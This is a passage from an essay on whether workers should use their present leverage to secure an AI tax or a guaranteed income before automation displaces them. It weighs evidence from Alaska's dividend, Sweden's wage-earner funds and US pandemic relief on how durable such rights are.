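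People have less leverage over a company that already has their data. In 2024, some programmers deleted or changed their answers on the website Stack Overflow to protest its agreement to share content with OpenAI. The site restored the answers and suspended some accounts. One person's data also adds very little to a model trained on text from millions of people, and companies increasingly train models on material that other models generate. Doctors or engineers with specialized knowledge might do better if they refused as a group to share it, but only until the models had learned it.

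### Should people secure these rights now?

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens. The same reasoning applies to most of these proposals. Workers can win more while employers and governments need them, and AI may reduce that need. Taking away a benefit is also often harder than refusing to grant it. Workers should therefore use their leverage now to win rights that will still help them when they have no leverage.

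The argument for acting now depends on whether an early campaign is more likely than a later one to give people a guaranteed income when they need it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a campaign today has a 30 percent chance of winning, and the law then has a 50 percent chance of surviving until people need it. Acting now gives them a 15 percent chance of having the income at that point. If a campaign launched after mass displacement would have only a 5 percent chance, they should act now despite the risk of repeal. If displacement made the demand so popular that the chance rose to 40 percent, they could wait.

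Acting early also has drawbacks. Nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, and a tax designed for today's models may not suit later ones. Workers would also have to use their leverage to seek a benefit they might never need, when they could ask for higher pay. So far, few American unions have gone on strike to demand an income for non-members.

#### Can a later government undo them?

A later government can repeal an ordinary law, and several have repealed or severely weakened measures like these. In 1983, Sweden's Social Democrats created funds that bought company shares on behalf of employees, a weaker version of a union plan from the 1970s. A center-right government abolished them less than ten years later, even though Swedish unions were still among the strongest in the world.

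Supporters of early action reply that people defend what they already have, as American pensioners have done. The Swedish funds don't contradict this, because they paid no individual a regular benefit to defend. Alaska is a tougher test of the claim, since nearly every household received a check. Residents protected the full dividend for more than thirty years, but since 2016 they have kept only a reduced one.

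Social Security pays benefits automatically, so opponents have to pass a law to cut them, whereas supporters of Alaska's dividend have had to win a vote every year since the 2017 ruling. The expanded American child tax credit also needed another vote to continue. In 2021, Congress temporarily increased the credit and sent monthly payments to the families of about 61 million children, and child poverty fell to a record low. The increase expired at the end of the year because supporters couldn't find enough votes to extend it, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022.

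The comparison is imperfect because Alaskans mostly live on wages, so losing $1,000 alarms them less than losing a pension alarms someone who depends on it. People who lived entirely on a dividend would probably fight harder for it. Alaskans also have no organization for dividend recipients with anything like AARP's money and membership.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal better than state law protects the dividend. The legislature has cut the dividend repeatedly, but it can't spend the principal without a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses and a majority of voters. A constitutional right to the dividend would be similarly hard to remove, but proposals to create one have failed in the legislature. Politicians have little reason to give up money they can use for other purposes, and they would be hardest to persuade once citizens had nothing to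 offer in return.

#### Are elections enough?

Many people would consider these devices unnecessary as long as displaced workers can vote and are numerous enough to win elections. The best recent evidence for this view is from 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work. The Senate voted 96–0 for a relief law that sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Nobody had to strike for the law, and many of the people it helped could not have, because they had no jobs.

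Alaska's experience can also support this view. Legislators argued in public about how to divide a limited budget, and voters could replace them every two years. If most voters had cared more about the dividend than about schools or low taxes, they could have elected a legislature that agreed. A right that no elected government can change might also protect bad policy. A compute strike, for example, could let a minority of keyholders obstruct a program that most voters had chosen.

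But the unemployed were in a stronger position during the pandemic than they would be after permanent displacement, because employers expected to need them again within months and the government could borrow against taxes they would later pay. Even so, the extra $600 a week ended after about four months, while unemployment was still above 10 percent. Becher and Stegmueller also found that, despite regular elections, legislators mostly ignored poorer constituents where unions were weak. The right to vote is probably enough to win help in an emergency, but there is much less evidence that it is enough to keep that help for decades.

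People who rely on elections also have a reason to act early, because elections depend on officials to count the votes and carry out the result. Workers could use some of the leverage they have now to secure fair district maps, independent courts, and laws that keep people in charge of elections, the police and the army. These protections would cost far less than a guaranteed income, and voters would need them to defend any income they won later.
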